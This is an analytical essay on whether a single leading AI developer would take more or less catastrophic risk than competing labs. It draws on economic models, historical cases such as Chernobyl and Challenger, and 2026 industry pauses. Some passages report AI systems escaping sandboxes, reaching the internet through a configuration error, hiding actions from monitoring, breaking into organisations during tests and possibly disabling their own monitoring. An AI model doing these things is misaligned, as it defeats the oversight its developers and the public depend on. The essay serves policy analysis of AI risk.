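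In Pinter's model, the chance of a disaster that destroys part of the economy's output rises with the total computing power that AI agents divert. Each owner is too small to affect that total noticeably, so it treats the danger as given and, in the simplest version of the model, buys too much AI. A leader that owned all the AI would have to account for its own effect on the danger, which is an advantage of a single leader. But the disaster cuts wages in the same proportion as profits, and an owner who counts only profits still ignores the workers' share of the loss.

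The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model likewise count only their own lost profits, and the economists note that firms would find it easier to go slowly if they counted any of the wider harm. A company can lose no more than it is worth, so if one worth $1 trillion causes $10 trillion of damage, others bear at least nine tenths of the loss.

The people who run the company may not bear its losses. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* suggests that managers' incentives probably favour short-term revenue over long-term safety, and argues that the owners of AI start-ups feel pressure simply to survive. A single leader does not face that pressure to survive, but its managers may still earn bonuses this year for taking a risk that materialises in five years.

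### What haste is worth to people who will die anyway

A leader who believes in the danger, can measure it and would die in a catastrophe might still accept more than a tiny risk. Bostrom's 2026 paper explains why by comparing building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that is fatal if untreated. The condition is ordinary mortality, which he hopes an aligned superintelligence could cure.

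Bostrom takes what he calls a person-affecting perspective, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. Let L0 be the years of life that someone can expect without superintelligence and L1 the years they can expect if it arrives and goes well. If the launch kills everyone with probability p, launching gives an expected (1 − p) × L1 years, while never launching gives L0. Launching increases life expectancy as long as p is below

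p* = 1 − L0/L1

Bostrom sets L0 at 40 years, roughly the average remaining life expectancy of people alive today. He sets L1 at 1,400 years, the average lifespan if people always had the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. The threshold is then 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the threshold would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33 percent.

The 97 percent comes from comparing launching now with never launching. Most leaders would have a third option, which is to wait while safety research makes the launch less dangerous. Bostrom's timing model adds it. People die at a yearly rate m0 before the launch (1/40, or 2.5 percent) and m1 after a successful one (1/1,400). The risk of catastrophe starts at p0 and shrinks at a rate r. Launching immediately maximises life expectancy only if

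p0 ≤ (m0 − m1)/(m0 + r)

If safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, r is about 0.105 and the cut-off is about 19 percent. If the risk starts at 50 percent, the best plan is to wait a little over nine years, until it has fallen to 19 percent. If research halves the risk every year, the cut-off is about 3 percent and the wait from the same starting point is about four years. At these rates of progress, the option to wait lowers the acceptable risk from 97 percent to between 3 and 19 percent.

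Safety research may also go much faster once developers have a finished system to study. When Bostrom adds this to the model, the best policy is often to develop the system quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before deploying it fully. This partly supports the case for a single leader, since a selfish leader without rivals would have the motive and the opportunity to pause. Bostrom finds a pause by a frontrunner relatively attractive because it needs no new regulator and ends when a competitor catches up.

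A single leader might also wait too long to launch. Bostrom compares such a leader to a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water. He thinks competition would probably keep several developers from delaying forever, and he worries more about a single dominant one.

### Objections to Bostrom's model

Bostrom warns that his analysis does not, on its own, support any particular policy. Nobody has full control over when superintelligence arrives, and he lists many ways a pause could go wrong, such as by driving the work into secret military programmes.

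Haggstrom thinks this caveat lets Bostrom off too lightly. He accuses Bostrom of presenting calculations that favour haste while leaving himself room to deny that he recommends it, and says the thought of policymakers reading the paper gives him nightmares. He has three main objections to the model itself:

- It leaves out future generations, whom Bostrom's earlier work put at the centre.
- It counts people's well-being but mostly ignores their preferences. Haggstrom suspects that the average person would not accept even a 1 percent chance of an AI apocalypse in exchange for living to 1,000.
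- It ignores consent. Haggstrom wants a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone takes such a step.

In a footnote, Bostrom allows p to stand for the expected fraction of humanity that dies at launch, which raises another objection. On that reading, because the simple threshold only compares life expectancies, it treats a 97 percent chance that everyone dies the same as the certain death of 97 percent of people, as long as any survivors live very long lives. Most people would find the second deal monstrous, and the first is arguably worse because it would probably leave nobody to carry on. Comparing life expectancies can't settle whether either deal is acceptable.

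Haggstrom raises good objections to using the model as a guide for governments. They are much weaker against using it to predict what a self-interested leader would do, because such a leader, like the model, ignores future generations and doesn't ask for consent.

### How much safety a year of waiting has to buy

A simpler calculation shows how the leader's own mortality affects the decision. Suppose launching today has a probability p of causing a catastrophe that kills the leader, and the leader has a probability m of dying from something else in the coming year. The leader hopes to live so long after a successful launch that the coming year hardly matters, so only the chance of reaching that long life counts.

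If the leader launches today, that chance is 1 − p. If the leader waits a year, during which research cuts the risk by c, it is (1 − m)(1 − p + c). Waiting is better when

c > m(1 − p)/(1 − m)

Suppose p, the risk from misaligned AI, is 20 percent. A self-interested leader with a 1 percent yearly chance of dying, roughly that of a man in his early sixties in a rich country, should wait a year only if that cuts the risk by more than 0.8 percentage points. At 5 percent, roughly the chance at eighty, waiting has to cut it by more than 4.2 points.

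An earlier model that Bostrom cites applies the same reasoning to humanity as a whole. It weighs the danger of deploying superintelligence against the danger of living without its protection, for example from engineered pandemics and nuclear war. The best time to launch is when the risk from AI has fallen to m/(m + r), where m is the yearly chance that humanity dies out from other causes and r is again the rate at which the risk from AI shrinks. Actors who mainly want to save themselves should use a larger m, because a person can die or a government can fall while humanity survives. They therefore launch at a higher risk than would be best for humanity.

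The table applies both formulas to a starting risk of 20 percent, with safety research removing a tenth of the remaining risk each year.

| Whose survival counts | Yearly risk while waiting | Cut needed to justify one year's wait | Risk at launch | Length of wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity, including future generations | 0.1% | 0.08 points | 0.9% | 29 years |
| A leader in the early sixties | 1% | 0.8 points | 9% | 8 years |
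| The average person alive today | 2.5% | 2.1 points | 19% | under a year |
| A leader of about eighty | 5% | 4.2 points | 20% | none |

The younger leader launches 21 years earlier than humanity should, at more than nine times the risk. The eighty-year-old launches immediately, and would do so at any risk up to 32 percent. Both leaders are well informed and want to survive, but they accept large risks because waiting is dangerous for them too.

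The third row complicates this because, by this calculation, a healthy leader in their early sixties is more cautious than the average living person should be, since many people alive today are old, ill or poor. Bostrom makes the same point about anyone who is comfortable and secure. A selfish leader may therefore move too fast for future generations but too slowly for a patient with cancer, so whether the leader takes "too much" risk depends partly on whose interests count.

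Real leaders also have motives to launch early that these formulas leave out. Bostrom mentions glory, profit and influence.

### The dangerous valley

Because a leader is willing to take more risk than is good for everyone else, an improvement in safety can make the world less safe. Guest and colleagues call this the "dangerous valley" problem. An example with made-up numbers shows how it works.

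Suppose a leader gains 20 units if it launches an AI successfully and loses 100 if the AI causes a catastrophe. It gains on average from launching if the risk of catastrophe is below 20/120, or about 17 percent. Everyone together, including the leader, gains 100 units from a successful launch but loses 10,000 in a catastrophe, so they gain on average only if the risk is below about 1 percent.

If the risk is 30 percent, the leader keeps the AI in the laboratory and nobody gets hurt. If its safety team then cuts the risk to 10 percent, the leader launches, because it gains 8 units on average, even though everyone together loses 910 on average. Cutting the risk to half a percent would have made the launch good for everyone. The valley lies between 1 and 17 percent, where the risk is low enough for the leader to launch but too high for society.

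The partial improvement does harm only if the leader would otherwise have waited for something better. If the leader would have lost patience and launched at 15 percent next year anyway, getting to 10 percent was a gain.

Safety work done by others can cause the same problem. If a university publishes a technique that makes any AI somewhat safer, it may reduce the risk from a selfish developer's system to a level that the developer would now accept but humanity should not. Guest and colleagues apply the same reasoning to decisions to start or continue training a powerful system, which may be dangerous before anyone deploys it. They also note that a developer can enter the valley by overestimating how safe its system is.

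Removing rivals narrows the valley because it lowers the risk the leader is willing to run. In Gan's terms, only the part of the hurdle that comes from the leader's own impatience remains. But the valley closes only if the leader's ratio of gains to losses matches everyone else's. Guest and colleagues mention one way to bring these ratios closer, a "windfall clause" under which developers give away profits above some very high level. In the example, halving the leader's gain from 20 units to 10 lowers the risk it will accept from 17 percent to 9 percent.

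### Why the winner of a race may be an optimist

So far the leader has known the true risk. In practice every developer has to estimate it, and their estimates differ.

Suppose five equally capable developers have systems ready to launch, each with a true risk of 20 percent. They estimate the risk at 4, 10, 20, 30 and 36 percent, so their average estimate is correct. All five are self-interested, have a 1 percent yearly chance of dying and expect research to remove a tenth of the remaining risk each year. According to the table, each should launch when it thinks the risk is below about 9 percent. The developer that estimates 4 percent launches today. The one that estimates 10 percent would have launched in a little over a year, the one that estimates 20 percent in eight years and the one that estimates 36 percent in more than 13.

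The world faces a 20 percent risk, even though the developers' estimates were right on average and no developer wanted to take that risk. The developer who underestimates the danger most makes the decision for everyone. More developers tend to make this worse, because the lowest of ten estimates is usually lower than the lowest of five.

Optimism also helps a developer take the lead. Rendall and colleagues argue that building very capable AI without regard for safety is faster and easier, and that those "prepared to throw safety out the window" may reach superintelligence first. People who think the work is too dangerous may never start an AI company, or may resign from one.

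In the experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, an unsafe choice moved a company further than a safe one, so the company that got furthest could not have been more careful than its opponent. But in the groups with the highest risk of a setback, the winners' and losers' rates of unsafe play were more closely related. A winner in those groups may have played unsafely partly because its opponent did.

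Ambition could distort the estimates as well. Haggstrom thinks Amodei is driven more by glory and ambition than by money, and fears this will make him find arguments for haste too convincing. Amodei later called for slowing down, which counts against this fear, at least as a prediction about what he would say in public.

A leader who won a race is probably unusually optimistic about the danger, and keeps the same beliefs after the rivals have gone. It then has time to change its mind, but sees little reason to, because its low estimate of the danger has served it well so far. A leader who got ahead in another way, for instance because a government merged several companies and appointed someone to run the result, need not be unusually optimistic.

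### Whose goals a self-interested leader wants its AI to serve

Even a leader that meets all four conditions wants an AI that does what the leader intends. Guest and colleagues define alignment this way, using the developer's intentions rather than the user's because companies build the most advanced systems to follow the developer's. Pinter notes that the researchers Anton Korinek and Avital Balwit distinguish alignment with an AI's operator from alignment with society. Self-interest gives a leader a direct reason to want only the first, with itself as the operator.

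Self-interest gives a leader reason to avoid AI that harms others when the leader would suffer from that harm too. Before releasing its chatbot model GPT-4 in 2023, OpenAI tested an early version trained only to be as helpful as possible. When a tester posed as a radical who wanted to slow AI progress, that version suggested assassinating leaders in the field and gave names. OpenAI then trained the model further to make it less harmful. Any company would have done so, because selling a chatbot that suggests murders would hurt its business.

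Self-interest gives an AI leader reason to prevent only the harms that would come back to it. A self-interested leader will work hard to stop its system from seizing power or embarrassing the company. It has no such reason to prevent the system from slowly making life worse for people who are not its customers and cannot sue, just as a water company may leave old pipes in a poor district.

A malevolent leader has as much self-interested reason as anyone to solve alignment, because someone who wants to spy on a whole population needs an AI that reliably obeys. Guest and colleagues call this the "bad principal" problem. Better alignment makes the AI more useful to such a leader and less risky to use.

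## What dominant organisations have done when they had time for caution

No AI developer has yet been a single leader, so nobody knows whether one would use the extra time for safety. The closest evidence comes from other industries, state programmes that had no competitor at home, and AI companies that paused their work while rivals were close behind.

### Banks with more to lose

A bank that faces little competition can expect good profits for many years. Economists call the value of those future profits the bank's charter value, because the owners lose them if the bank fails and its charter (its licence to operate) ends. In *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, Keeley (1990) tested whether competition had lowered this value and so pushed American banks to take more risk.

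The argument depends on deposit insurance, a government fund that repaid depositors when a bank failed and charged every bank the same rate however risky it was. The owners of a risky bank kept the winnings from a gamble, while the fund bore much of the loss. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a gamble has an even chance of earning the owners $60 million or ruining the bank. If the charter they would lose is worth $100 million, gambling costs them $20 million on average. If new competitors reduce the charter's value to $30 million, the same gamble earns them $15 million on average.

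Keeley studied 85 large bank holding companies from 1970 to 1986 and found that those with more market power held more capital against losses. They also paid lower interest on large uninsured deposits, which suggests that depositors thought them safer. Later studies of the link between charter value and risk had mixed results.

A single AI leader would have an enormous charter value. Even with close rivals, Anthropic was worth around $1.3 trillion in late November 2026, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026). But charter value discourages owners only from gambles that could make them lose their charter. A government that relied on the leader's AI for defence might not dare to close the leader the way regulators close failing banks.

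### Garages that fail fewer cars

*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined 28 million vehicle emissions tests from more than 11,000 facilities. Drivers pay the garage for the test and want their cars to pass, but the harm falls mostly on the people nearby who breathe the exhaust. Harm from AI would often fall mostly on outsiders too.

Garages with more competitors passed cars at higher rates. They were also more likely to lose the customers whose cars they failed, so being strict lost them more business. The study was observational, so some of the pattern could come from differences between the places where garages cluster. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes a similar result for carmakers. The researchers measured each company's market share and how many similar cars a buyer could choose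 instead, and found that fiercer competition led to more cheating.

This evidence applies best to requests that an AI developer ought to refuse. A customer turned away by one company can try another, just as a driver can try the next garage, but a single leader would not have to worry about that. The evidence is little help in judging whether a developer would rush its own research.

We can learn little from the banks and garages about a leader with no rivals. The studies compared firms facing more and less competition, and all of those firms had to obey rules set by others. Less competition made it cheaper for a garage to follow the emissions standard, but the garage did not have to devise the standard or want clean air.

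### The Soviet nuclear programme

The Soviet nuclear programme had no competitor inside the country. Its Mayak plant in the Urals made plutonium for the first Soviet bombs, and from 1949 it dumped radioactive waste into the Techa river, which villagers downstream used for drinking water. In 1957 a waste tank at the plant exploded after its cooling failed. The authorities evacuated about 10,000 people and did not publicly admit the accident until 1989.

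Much of the haste came from the Soviet Union trying to catch up with the United States. Mayak is therefore a better example of a follower in a race than of a leader. Secrecy and distance made the damage worse, since the villagers did not know what was in the river and the officials who set the production targets were not exposed to it.

Chernobyl is a better test because it was a civilian power station, and no other supplier could take its customers. The control rods in its type of reactor were supposed to stop the nuclear reaction, but they had graphite sections, so inserting them could briefly speed the reaction up. Engineers saw this happen at a plant in Lithuania in 1983. The designers wrote to other plants about it, but nobody fixed the rods, and the operators at Chernobyl did not understand the danger.

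In April 1986 the Chernobyl operators were preparing a safety test when the regional grid controller asked them to keep supplying electricity. That delayed the test by about nine hours and left it to the night shift. When the night shift pressed the shutdown button, the power surged and the reactor exploded. Two workers died within hours, and another 28 died of radiation sickness in the following months.

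Three years passed between the discovery of the control rod flaw and the Chernobyl explosion, and no rival would have gained anything if the ministry had used that time to change the rods. Secrecy explains this failure better than rivalry does, because the people running the reactor had not been told about the flaw. Distance also mattered, because the designers worked in Moscow and did not face the danger that killed operators at the plant.

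The same could happen at an AI company with no competitors. Its researchers might find that a model sometimes disables its own monitoring, tell a few colleagues, and leave the engineers who deploy the model unaware of how serious the problem is.

### The anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk

The Soviet biological weapons programme may be the closest historical match to a single leader. The United States ended its offensive programme in 1969. The Soviet Union signed a treaty banning such weapons in 1972, then secretly built the largest programme in the world.

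In April 1979 a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk released anthrax spores into the air, and at least 66 people died. Ken Alibek, a senior scientist in the Soviet biological weapons programme who later emigrated to the United States, wrote that workers had removed a clogged filter and the next shift started the machinery before anyone replaced it. Officials blamed contaminated meat. Boris Yeltsin, then the Russian president, acknowledged in 1992 that the military was responsible, and a team led by the American biologist Matthew Meselson found that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

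Rivalry played a part here, although the Soviet programme had little real competition. Alibek wrote that he had believed the Americans were lying when they said they had stopped. The programme was many years ahead but still behaved as though it were racing, as one would expect of a leader that does not know it is ahead.

Rivalry does not explain the missing filter, though, because replacing it would have taken very little time. Secrecy better explains what followed. Doctors in the city had to work out for themselves what was killing their patients, and no outsider could force the laboratory to improve. The programme's purpose also matters, because leaders who broke a treaty to get weapons that could kill whole cities were unlikely to make protecting strangers a high priority.

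### NASA after the space race

NASA worked in public and had no malevolent aim. By the 1980s it had won the race to the Moon, and the American government had made the space shuttle its main satellite launcher. Europe's Ariane rocket competed for commercial customers, but no other American organisation could take over NASA's work.

The pressure to hurry came mostly from NASA's own promises. NASA had justified the shuttle's cost by saying the shuttle would fly often. It planned to reach 24 flights a year by 1990, but managed nine in 1985.

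The night before *Challenger* launched in January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, advised against launching below 12°C because cold might stiffen the boosters' rubber seals. NASA managers objected, and Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers. The temperature at launch was about 2°C. A seal failed, and all seven people on board died.

The official investigation of the Challenger accident found that the managers who made the final decision did not know that Thiokol had at first advised against launching. The physicist Richard Feynman, one of the investigators, found that NASA managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000, whereas engineers put it nearer 1 in 100. NASA was therefore a partly reckless leader, and outside rivalry explains little of its recklessness. Bad news did not reach the top, which had the same effect as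 secrecy, and the managers were not risking their own lives.

NASA then stopped flying the shuttle for 32 months while it redesigned the boosters. It had no American competitor, which helped make such a long pause possible, but it used this freedom only after seven deaths and a presidential investigation. In 2003 it lost a second shuttle, *Columbia*, and another seven people, and investigators blamed some of the same habits.

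NASA and the Soviet laboratory were both protected from domestic competition, and both failed. NASA stopped and fixed the fault in public, while the laboratory falsely blamed the resulting deaths on contaminated meat. Part of the difference was that NASA answered to a president, Congress and the press. A single AI leader that answered to nobody could behave like the Soviet laboratory even if its managers were as well-meaning as NASA's.

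### Two navies with nuclear reactors

Disasters make some organisations famous, so a list of famous cases will make dominant organisations look worse than they are. One counterexample is the American nuclear navy, which has run reactors at sea since 1955 and reports that it has never had a reactor accident.

The Soviet navy also had no domestic competitor and faced the same foreign enemy. In 1961 a reactor on the submarine K-19 lost cooling. There was no backup cooling system, and eight of the men who improvised one died within weeks. In 1985 a reactor exploded during refuelling at a naval yard and killed ten people.

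Leadership probably explains some of the difference. Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the American programme for three decades, interviewed officers himself and sailed on the first sea trials of nearly every nuclear submarine, so he would have shared the consequences of a bad reactor. But the Americans were also ahead, and the Soviet Union had hurried K-19 into service to match them. The comparison fits both the explanation that careful people in charge make reactors safer and the explanation that countries cut corners when they are behind. The anthrax laboratory helps to separate the two, because it was careless despite being far ahead.

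### Anthropic's promise to wait if it has a lead

Anthropic has come close to writing the slack claim into its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Bengio and colleagues' *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts 12 companies that published or updated such frameworks in 2025. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic used to commit to pausing development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

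Anthropic replaced that commitment in February 2026. In the new version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. One executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

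The new policy includes a promise for the case in which Anthropic is in the lead. It applies when two conditions hold:

1. Anthropic has built, or is about to build, a "highly capable" model. In the February version, this meant roughly a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one.
2. Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon build such a model.

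Anthropic will then delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has "a significant lead".

Suppose Anthropic is ten months ahead and needs six months of safety work. It pauses development to do that work, but a rival speeds up and after four months is only two months behind. If Anthropic decides that two months is not a significant lead, the promise no longer applies, even though a third of the safety work is unfinished.

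Anthropic's second promise is that if every competitor that has such a model, or is about to have one, can show strong safety measures, it will match those measures, delaying if necessary. Neither promise applies when a close competitor is careless, which is when the pressure to race is greatest. Anthropic can still choose to pause in that case, as it stated more clearly in April 2026. By July it had added that it "would strongly consider" pausing in cases that the promises do not cover.

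The July version also narrowed the first condition. If AI tools are greatly speeding up research but overall progress is no faster than before, Anthropic will not count the threshold as crossed. Since the promise to wait depends on that threshold, Anthropic could be ahead with a very useful research AI and still not be obliged to delay.

The policy is good evidence that a company worried about catastrophe thinks it would lose too much by promising long pauses while rivals are close. It is weaker evidence that a leader would wait, because Anthropic decides for itself whether it has a significant lead and whether its safety argument is strong enough, and it can rewrite the policy. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum by someone who pushed for the change, points out that Anthropic always had the right to rewrite it. Anthropic dropped the older promise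 about two and a half years after making it. A reckless leader would presumably never make such a promise, and a malevolent one could make it and ignore it.

### Pauses in 2026

AI companies also paused in 2026 without being far ahead. In August, OpenAI paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, a closed testing environment (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). Later that month, Anthropic wrote in a post about its security that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused some riskier training for several weeks. Its models had broken into three organisations during tests.

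In September an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and resumed 11 days later, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* (2026). During the pause, OpenAI had AI agents try to break out of its research systems, and they escaped sandboxes, moved between machines and reached the live internet. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* (2026) describes moving this work into offline environments.

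OpenAI's short pause in training led to repairs that might otherwise have come later, but it is harder to know how complete they were. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research groups, had found a flaw that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

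OpenAI also decided in late September to halt the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* (2026).

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. He said no incident had prompted the delay (Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, 2026). Anthropic wanted to better protect its model weights and improve alignment, and it was moving more than 100 additional employees to this work. Separately, it had paused the general release of some new models until it could better detect misuse, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026).

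Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). The leading American companies are often only a few months apart, so that delay would use up about half the lead over a rival three months behind. In Gan's model of AI races, the jointly optimal takeoff was 51 months longer than the one that racing labs chose.

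### How much the pauses cost

*Same Song, New Ticker* (2026), a sceptical post on the blog Tech Trenches, objects that outsiders cannot verify the delay because they never saw the original start date and won't see training begin. Anthropic had also told investors about the delay in October, before its shares began trading. The post still accepts that Anthropic moved something, because a false statement to investors carries legal risk.

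The delay does not seem to have hurt Anthropic financially. Its shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened that morning (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy the shares that day, so the rise may have had little to do with the delay. Anthropic had released updated versions of its Fable and Mythos models three weeks earlier.

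Anthropic appears to have given up more in an earlier decision. Amodei wrote in October, as quoted by Tech Trenches, that Anthropic had held back Mythos from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". If that is accurate, it is the best example so far of an AI company giving up some of its lead for caution. But this is the company's own account, and the lead was only a few months.

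These pauses show that AI companies can stop for days or weeks even with rivals close behind, so the slack claim is too strong if it means that competition rules out caution. They do not show what a company would do with a two-year lead. OpenAI's pauses in August and September and Anthropic's in August followed security failures, much as NASA stopped after *Challenger*, though the harm was far smaller. Amodei says no particular incident prompted Anthropic's November delay, but it came four months after the company disclosed its models' break-ins, so it is not clear evidence of a company acting before anything goes wrong.

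Rivals may have encouraged some of this caution. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes a "Race to the Top" in which companies push each other to adopt safety practices. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which he says then become much more interested in it. He adds that a leading company can influence others more strongly, although being ahead also speeds up the field.

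With a single leader, pressure from staff and customers to be careful would mostly disappear. An engineer who disliked the leader's safety record could resign, but would have no comparable company to join, and customers would have no safer product of the same quality to buy. A trustworthy leader might not need that pressure, but a self-interested one would have less reason to be careful, even though it would also have less reason to hurry.

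## Fewer independent developers and the power to stop unsafe projects

A single leader would mean fewer developers who might launch a dangerous system, even if it were no more careful than its rivals would have been. People who favour a single leader often add that it could use its own AI to stop anyone else from building a dangerous system. People tend to treat these as one argument because both conclude that there would be fewer dangerous launches, but they require very different things of the leader.

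### Drawing from an urn

One commenter on Hadshar and Davidson's note compares building a very capable AI to drawing a ball from an urn of aligned and misaligned systems. Each project means more draws, and one bad draw could be a catastrophe. The commenter therefore wants people to draw as rarely as possible and do safety research between draws to improve the mix in the urn.

Suppose three careful developers each launch a system that has a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that all three launches go well is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73 percent, so the chance of a catastrophe is about 27 percent. With one careful developer, it is 10 percent. The risk is higher with three developers even without a race, since each takes as much care as the single developer.

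But one reckless developer whose system has a 50 percent chance of causing a catastrophe is more dangerous than all three careful ones combined. Merging the three would make the world safer only if the merged project's risk stayed below 27 percent.

The risk of a catastrophe is still a little lower if the reckless developer launches alone. If two of the careful developers also launched, it would rise from 50 percent to 1 − 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 60 percent. So having fewer developers lowers the risk whoever leads, but only by removing the risk that the others added, which is small if they were careful.

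The danger also depends more on the number of launches than on the number of developers. A lone leader that launches three systems, each with an independent 10 percent risk, creates the same 27 percent risk as three developers that launch one each. The leader has less reason to rush, but nothing prevents it from launching more than one system.

### Whether a good system can make up for a bad one

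The urn argument assumes that aligned systems can't contain a misaligned one. The commenter defends this by arguing that attack is easier than defence, because people are easy to kill, threats against their families can make them give in, and terrorists often succeed. The commenter doubts that a three-month head start over a misaligned system would help an aligned one much.

Another participant replies that one good developer might save the rest. It could find a way to align advanced AI and share it. Or it could find evidence that ordinary training makes AI seek power, strong enough that every other developer would have to check for the problem. Suppose each developer has a 40 percent chance of solving alignment, independently of the others. The chance that nobody solves it is 60 percent with one developer and about 8 percent with five.

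The same change of assumption changes the result of the first example. If one aligned system is enough to protect everyone, the three careful developers cause a catastrophe only when all three fail, a probability of 0.1 percent. The probability for the single careful developer stays at 10 percent.

The risk could be anywhere in between. There is a 27 percent chance that one or two of the three systems fail. If the aligned systems contain the misaligned ones in a fraction d of those cases, the total risk is 0.1% + (1 − d) × 27%, which is below 10 percent if d is above about 63 percent.

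The participant who made this reply expects the good developer's influence to matter more at today's capabilities and for the next few years. That could reverse once AI can design weapons able to end the world. If so, the case for having few developers gets stronger as AI becomes more powerful, but a single leader would also become harder to restrain.

### Systems that fail together

Three developers that use similar methods may not fail independently, because they may all make the same mistake. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives an example of how much this matters. If ten safety techniques each fail 10 percent of the time and only a joint failure is dangerous, the risk is one in ten billion when the failures are independent, but 10 percent when the techniques always fail together.

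Dung and Mai then compared seven alignment techniques to see which conditions would defeat each one. The cheap techniques, including training on people's ratings, training on another AI's ratings, and having a weaker AI supervise a stronger one, shared almost all their weaknesses. For example, deception that appears early in training might defeat all three. Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and it rests more on argument than on experiments.

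There is more data on ordinary mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for random guessing. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when different companies had built them. On the two leaderboards in the study, coming from the same company raised agreement by only about 2 to 7 percentage points.

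*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a similar pattern in forecasts on 568 questions, with correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. But *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that researchers have to choose what independent answers would look like before they can call agreement excessive. If one wrong answer is especially tempting, even independent test-takers will often choose it. A shared wrong answer on a test is also weak evidence that two systems would turn on people under the same conditions.

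The table shows how a shared flaw changes the earlier numbers. In the third row, each careful developer still has a 10 percent risk, but a flaw common to all three accounts for 5 percentage points of that risk.

| Developers | Chance that at least one system fails | Chance that all fail |
|---|---|---|
| One careful | 10% | 10% |
| Three careful, independent | 27% | 0.1% |
| Three careful, partly shared flaw | 19% | 5% |
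| Three careful, always fail together | 10% | 10% |
| One reckless | 50% | 50% |
| One reckless and two careful, independent | 60% | 0.5% |

The more developers tend to fail together, the less their number matters. Having a single leader then prevents fewer dangerous launches than the urn model implies, and having several developers gives less protection when one fails than its supporters hope.

### The most optimistic developer acts

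Besides accidents, there is the risk that the most optimistic developer launches while others wait, as in the earlier example of five developers with different estimates of the danger. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) is about situations in which any one of several people can take an action that affects everyone. For example, many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia, but one person was enough. In 1859, the landowner Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two, reportedly saying that a few "could do little harm". Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

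In the paper's model, each of N agents estimates the value of an initiative and acts if the estimate is above zero. The estimates are right on average, but each contains a random error with a standard deviation of 1. If the true value is −1, nobody should act, but a single agent wrongly goes ahead 16 percent of the time. The chance that at least one of N agents goes ahead is 1 − 0.84^N, which is 40 percent for three agents, about 50 percent for four and 58 percent for five.

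The curse arises even though all these agents want what is best for everyone, because the agent with the highest estimate decides. Giving the decision to one agent removes the curse, and Bostrom and colleagues illustrate this with a rule that only the tallest may decide. The risk then falls back to 16 percent, although the tallest agent can still make mistakes.

Having a single AI leader is like letting the tallest agent decide for the group, except that height is unrelated to optimism, while a developer's lead may depend on it. If the leader got ahead because it was the most optimistic of five developers, the chance that it wrongly goes ahead with a project is still 58 percent after the other four are gone.

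A majority vote does better than either arrangement. If the five agents vote and all obey the result, they wrongly go ahead only about 3 percent of the time, because at least three of them have to make the same mistake. So a group can avoid the curse without a single leader. But the vote has to bind the agent who most wants to go ahead. Bostrom and colleagues also note that people who thought an initiative was a bad idea may never have acquired the ability to carry it out. A vote limited to capable parties would then exclude them.

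*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* raises a different objection. A sensible agent would notice that nobody else had acted and take that as a warning. In one of its examples, 15 agents each have impressions that are right 75 percent of the time. Those who think acting is a good idea act only about 15 percent of the time, because they treat the others' inaction as evidence against it. A single AI leader has no equally advanced developer whose restraint could serve as a warning.

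### What rivals find in each other's systems

Rivals can also warn each other directly. In June and July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own safety tests on each other's public models, with some external safeguards switched off. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports Anthropic's finding that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often helped simulated users with clearly harmful requests, such as planning terrorist attacks. In most cases, asking was enough. OpenAI's o3 behaved as well as or better than Anthropic's own models in most of the tests.

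Anthropic in turn learned about weaknesses in its models from OpenAI's findings. Bowman and colleagues argue that tests can be designed in so many ways that no research team can explore every useful one alone.

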